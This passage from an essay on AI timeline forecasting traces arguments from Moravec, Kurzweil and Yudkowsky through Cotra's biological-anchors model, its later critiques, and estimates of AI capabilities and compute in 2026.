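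Duch gave Japan's Fifth Generation project as an example of fast hardware achieving little. This government programme of the 1980s advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform. He thought the hard problems were how to represent complex knowledge and common sense, which a faster machine would not solve. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while by his estimate AI's computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. That gap is a fair reason to expect little from any software of the time. But the Fifth Generation engineers had sped up a method that was never going to produce common sense, and Moravec had no way to tell in advance which methods would benefit from more speed.

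### Kurzweil's case for reverse engineering

Kurzweil expected the missing knowledge to come from studying the brain. As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument, the resolution of brain scanners in space and time was doubling each year, databases of brain measurements were growing at about the same rate, and working models followed soon after the data. In a talk that appears in Edge's *The Singularity*, he said he had mathematically modelled progress in reverse engineering the brain, as well as in computers and communications. He was in effect adding a second trend to the falling price of computing, but this trend measures how much data people have about the brain rather than how well they understand it.

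Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article. They argued that a faster computer only runs today's software faster, and that better software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which had barely begun. They also expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress, because the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find and the harder it becomes to understand. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces the central passage on this brake.

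Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post by Al Fin, reprints long extracts from both sides. Allen and Greaves had written that trends such as Kurzweil's "work until they don't". He answered that they were confusing a single technology with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, but computing kept improving because transistors replaced them. On the brain, he argued that its design cannot contain more information than the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes without its repetition. If every circuit were unique, as he took Allen to be claiming, the design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes. He concluded that the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times. He proposed that researchers learn how types of neurons and larger modules work and use that knowledge to guide AI, rather than simulate a whole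 brain without understanding it.

The genome argument is good evidence that the brain's initial design is repetitive, but not that anyone will find that design soon, since even a short design can take a very long time to discover. Kurzweil himself conceded that the translation from genome to brain is not straightforward.

The opposing case also had little evidence behind it. In *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts objected that the article offers too little evidence to judge whether progress would be too slow, and that both sides would need comparable measurements of progress in neuroscience and AI. Its summary lists three possible routes to the software: understand the brain, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045, and they dismissed the last because AI research did not seem to be improving exponentially.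 In 2012, a year after their article, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two consumer graphics cards and won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but AI researchers turned out not to need to wait for neuroscience to advance.

### Yudkowsky's general objection

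Yudkowsky thinks a more accurate estimate of the brain's operations per second would not have helped either man. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. The first can be read from a graph. The second is hard to measure, and "we know almost nothing" about the third. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and human-level AI becomes possible once the available computing power meets it. The brain shows only how much computing power one system uses, and evolution built that system by very different methods, so its figure may be far from the amount at which human-level AI becomes possible.

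He was confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could manage with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do almost everything in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one far more easily than the reverse. But an unskilled designer might need far more operations than the brain uses, or might fail no matter how many were available.

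Yudkowsky illustrated the objection with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could first be supplied with 20 watts. Laptops have run on roughly that since the 1990s. People see that the comparison is absurd because they know that chips and neurons use energy differently. He argued that chips and neurons use computation just as differently, and that comparing their operations seems more reasonable only because people know less about computation.

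The analogy works against any claim that equal consumption by itself implies equal ability, but it goes too far if it suggests that computation is as uninformative as electricity. A program gives the same answers on an efficient chip as on a wasteful one, so power consumption is a very poor guide to ability. But more computation often does improve a program's answers, as it did in chess. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec makes a more modest claim, that evolution is a blind designer, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain should not find it too hard to match one. Yudkowsky replied that, by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders, and in his judgement they had not. This is a better objection than the 20-watt analogy because it compares Moravec's theory with what machines could do.

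Several readers defended the importance of hardware in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that forecasters should give computing power the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort in AI had grown by only a few. Computing power also helps produce the software, since researchers with more of it can run more experiments. Christiano used chess to separate the two contributions. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer world championship with about 50 times less spending on computing than the actual winner, and modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a factor of 1,000. By that measure, hardware looks more important. But software looks more important if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old software cannot reach that level with any practical amount of computing.

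Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested why the answer depends on the question. He proposed that more computing power improves each method within a certain range, that the gains shrink quickly above that range, and that newer methods have wider ranges. If he is right, Moravec and Duch were each describing part of the same process. Researchers at 1 MIPS could not discover methods that only work at much higher speeds, and the Fifth Generation engineers could not get far by adding computing power beyond their method's range.

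### Adding better methods to the formula

The yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, owing to better methods, is called *algorithmic progress*. It belongs in the formula for hardware parity because it closes the gap from the other side. If hardware per dollar improves by a factor h each year, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor a each year, then:

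years to close the gap = log(B/C) ÷ log(h × a)

B is still the brain estimate, and C is the computing speed that $1,000 buys at the start. *Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by the accumulated gains from better methods. It grows by a factor of h × a each year if spending stays the same. The table uses hardware growth of 1.4-fold a year, about the rate Epoch AI found for the graphics chips popular in machine learning.

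| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to close a millionfold gap | Years if today's methods are also 1,000 times less efficient than the brain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 62 |
| Threefold | 10 | 14 |
| Sixfold | 6 | 10 |

The middle column assumes, though nobody has verified it, that today's methods are as efficient as the brain, so that a computer with B operations per second could already do a person's intellectual work. Starting the same calculation in 1999, with Moravec's millionfold gap and threefold algorithmic progress a year, predicts human-level AI on a $1,000 computer by about 2009, which did not happen. Either methods improved more slowly than that, or the methods of 1999 were far less efficient than the brain. Both are probably true, and for some abilities the methods of 1999 would have failed on a computer of any size.

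Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt about any constant rate. The forecast he was criticising assumed that better methods halve the required computation every two or three years. If so, researchers using the methods of 2006 should be able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times the original computing power, which he thought plainly false. A smooth average can describe improvements to one family of methods, but it doesn't account for the times when researchers abandon that family for something new.

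Recent measurements are nevertheless high. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, better methods account for about five-sixths of the yearly doublings in the formula, and the price curve that Moravec and Kurzweil drew accounts for the rest. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Even so, he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is close to what Shulman had argued. These rates also mostly describe *training compute*, the total computation used to produce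 a system. The hardware-parity formula uses *running compute*, the computation per second needed to operate the finished system, and the two need not fall at the same speed.

### How the software was found

Capable AI came from training large neural networks on large computers, so Moravec's account fits the history much better than Kurzweil's. The basic idea of artificial neural networks came from biology, but it dates from the 1940s, long before high-resolution brain scanning. Engineers improved the networks mainly by trying changes and keeping those that worked. This is roughly the trial and error that Moravec described, and it sped up as computers got faster.

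Moravec even anticipated how companies would divide the work. In 1998 he imagined big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would process large training sets and distil the results into programs for millions of cheaper machines. He wrongly expected the commercial robot industry to pay for this, with perception and movement coming first and reasoning later. The breakthrough to general ability came instead from language models, which learn from enormous collections of text. That text supplied much of the accumulated knowledge Hanson had asked about. Computing power made it possible to learn from the text, but people first had to write it and put it online, and trends in computer prices could not have been used to predict when they would do so.

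The history also shows that the largest computers were the ones that mattered, which answers Hanson's question. David Villa, another of the 1998 commentators, had asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI, if only to prove that human-level intelligence was possible. Moravec replied that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions, that too few people believed it would pay off, and that he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". Once companies believed it would pay off, they spent far more than that on training, years before a $1,000 machine reached his target of 10^14 operations per second.

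## Biological anchors and the cost of training

Companies had to spend so much because training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when hardware would be fast enough to run it, but that hardware may still be far too slow to train it.

### Running a model and training it

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP in all. A machine at Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 operations per second could therefore produce nearly 300 tokens a second, if its memory were fast enough. But training GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP, which would take the same machine 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years.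 A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take it about 32,000 years.

Moravec's factory computer, a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would cut these times to 12 days and 32 years. But his forecast date doesn't account for the cost of such a machine. A company would need about 116,000 machines of 10^14 operations per second to perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which would cost $116 million at Moravec's price of $1,000 each. Someone with only $1,000 to spend would have to wait almost 17 more doublings after hardware parity to do the same training in the same time, or 25 years at 18 months per doubling. The date of human-level AI therefore depends heavily on how much somebody will pay to train it.

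People also take a long time to learn. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain performs about 10^23 operations by the age of 32, about as many as GPT-3's training took. A *biological anchor* is a quantity like this, taken from biology and used to guess how much compute it would take to train human-level AI.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined six anchors into one forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target is slightly different from human-level AI, because a model might be transformative without matching people at everything. Later writers mostly apply her dates to both.

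She started from Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and allowed the model ten times as much, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than the brain. The model would thus perform 10^16 FLOP per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. From the ratios in existing networks, she inferred that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training compute is then:

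training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second. N is the number of data points the model must learn from, which grows with roughly the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. H is the *effective horizon length*, which is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. H is about one word for a model learning to predict the next word, and could be a year for a model learning to carry out year-long projects. If F is 10^16, H is about nine hours (3.2 × 10^4 seconds) and N is some 10^14, multiplying the three gives a training requirement of about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

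Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Most tasks mix skills with short and long horizons, and H is an average that depends on the mixture. In one of her examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises H from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. She therefore divided the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor.

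| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Largest gain from better methods by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a child, with an allowance for worse methods | 10^28 | 5% | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 100-fold |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with horizons of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 1,000-fold |
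| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | More than evolution | Not estimated | 10% | Not estimated |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, which is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because neural networks need much more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra argued that if that were enough, some company would already have built the model. She therefore ruled out anything smaller and assigned less probability to everything up to 10^27 FLOP, which raised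 the median to 10^28.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, this totals 10^41 FLOP. She had shifted the lifetime anchor but did not shift this one, although she thought engineers could improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations.

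### From computation to dates

Cotra forecast how much computation a developer could buy each year and how far better methods would reduce the computation needed for training. According to Epoch AI's summary of her assumptions, the price of computing halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run grows quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better methods halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. From these forecasts, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

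The limits keep the last figure from being higher. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP. After a millionfold fall in prices, a dollar would buy 10^23 FLOP, and 1% of America's 2020 GDP, about $200 billion, would buy 2 × 10^34. With the full gain from better methods, the long-horizon median drops to 10^34, which is just affordable. The evolution median drops only to 10^36, which is still too expensive even with some economic growth.

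Like Moravec and Kurzweil, Cotra started with the brain's operations per second and extrapolated the price of computing. She replaced their fixed $1,000 with a forecast of spending, included the cost of producing the software, added a separate rate of algorithmic progress, and gave a probability for each year. The brain estimate matters more in her forecast than in theirs. An AI model that takes ten times the computation to run usually has more parameters and so needs more training data. A tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore changes the training compute of the three horizon anchors about a hundredfold.

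*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* contrasts Cotra's many inputs with Kurzweil's simpler graphs and notes that her distribution is still wide. When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

### Bounds instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. He defended it in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On this reading, the 2052 median matters less than the ends of the range.

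The upper end is fairly well supported. Cotra put the chance that evolution's amount of computation or less would be enough at 90%. Evolution produced human intelligence without any pressure to save computation, and engineers had already taught machines to recognise objects with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution spent on the same ability. An undiscovered method that needs less computation would only bring the date forward. The lower end is weaker because it depends mainly on the argument that companies would already have built transformative AI if it were cheap. That argument shows that the methods of 2020 were not good enough at that price, but it gives little indication of how fast they would improve.

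The record so far fits this reading. Nothing has made the upper bound look too low, and the early dates that Cotra gave little weight now look much more likely.

### Why the dates moved

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended her model to include AI systems speeding up AI research, and his median was 2043.

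*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published by the essayist Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, reviewed the forecast's record using a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had compared Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, though they didn't account for companies also running their training for longer. Their main error was to put algorithmic progress at 1.3-fold a year when it was about threefold, which accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure in Cotra's report.

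The assumed growth rate of training compute moves the forecast by a decade. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^11 times GPT-3's training compute. At 3.6-fold growth a year, training compute would reach the anchor in about 21 years, in 2041. At 10.7-fold growth, it would take 11 years, until 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

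Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not aim at it directly, as they could at an image benchmark. Both her rate and the unadjusted 1.7-fold were far too low. Later research found that the rate differs about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

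Her limits on algorithmic progress also proved too low. Threefold progress a year from 2020 to 2026 compounds to about 730-fold, well above the 100-fold she allowed for the whole century on the two anchors that require the least compute. Even with the faster growth, the simple division would give 2035 at the earliest if the medium-horizon anchor's limit stayed at 1,000-fold.

### Did the inputs fail, or the method?

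Alexander concluded that the framework was sound, because progress had come from larger computers, as Cotra assumed, and the gains from better methods could be expressed as a multiple of computation. He attributed the wrong forecast to one bad input. He also granted that Yudkowsky's reasoning had produced a better forecast. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050 even if existing methods were too slow, because people would find others. Existing methods have been fast enough so far.

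A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that the method had failed and that Yudkowsky was right about why. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, since the errors partly cancel, but not when one could be off by many orders of magnitude. Averaging several anchors helps only if the process that produces them is sound, and the critic took the evolution anchor, which mostly counts computation in worms' nervous systems, as a sign that it wasn't. Alexander had already argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the medium horizon alone gives nearly the same date. The critic thought that a forecaster who offers absurd extremes should also be trusted less about the middle.

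Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing the inputs he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. To Cotra's defenders, this shows that the framework worked when given better inputs. A critic asked why he did not simply admit that his intuition came first, if the same model can yield 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions. That is a reasonable defence of the spreadsheet as an aid to thinking, but an outsider in 2020 would still have had no way to know whose inputs to believe.

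They also disagree about test-time compute, which means letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. Alexander saw it as a change in the trend around 2024, too small to count as the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. The LessWrong critic thought it did count, because it improved AI without the usual growth in training. Another reader replied that long calculations soon cost more than hiring a person. Test-time compute at least exposed a gap in Cotra's model. She had corrected Moravec by estimating the compute needed to train a model instead of the compute needed to run it, and developers then found that they could trade some of one for the other.

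A more technical objection came from David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to guess how much less efficient the AI methods of 2020 were than the brain. She relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet her model applies algorithmic progress from 2020 on, as if the answer were specific to that year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, moving the starting point by 20 years changes the compute requirement by a factor of more than a billion. Alexander called the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it. It is a serious problem, and better measurements of algorithmic progress do not fix it, because they show how fast algorithms improve but not which starting point to use.

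### What the newest forecasts imply for the anchors

By late 2026, forecasters' central estimates had moved to well before 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

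In November METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this as their main reason to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to human-level AI, will arrive before 2028.

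Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in that study, reached a similar view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz collected the revised forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and noted that many sceptics remain.

If these forecasts are right, Cotra made another large error besides the one about algorithmic progress. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods if algorithmic progress has been threefold a year since 2020, and about 5 × 10^30 at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues measured. Both figures are at least thousands of times lower than the medium-horizon median. AI that could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 would probably have needed roughly 10^30 to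 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is close to the short-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 20%.

METR's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks that a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length describes how the model learns. Alexander treats them as the same when he says he thinks the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of human-level AI. Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next token, which has a very short horizon, and they can now do work that takes a person many hours. This is evidence for the short-horizon anchor. Cotra had described the possibility that short-horizon training could produce such abilities in 2020, as one of three she could not decide between.

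### What AI can do in late 2026

METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks are that long. In January Cotra had predicted that this figure would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

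In August, she reviewed AI's progress on other abilities in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Anthropic's Claude Fable had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted in January.

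Frontier models need less compute to run than Moravec or Kurzweil expected a mind to need. Cotra estimates that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is less than half of Moravec's estimate for the brain and 1/500 of Kurzweil's higher estimate.

They were still not human-level AI. In August Cotra judged that no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, including finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and photographers, and tracking replies. She thought unreliability and poor judgement would be serious obstacles in a project of that size. AI also could not turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure that stays as good as the best human-made ones for ten hours. In the card game Slay the Spire 2, AI agents played well below the level of a top player with 50 hours of practice.
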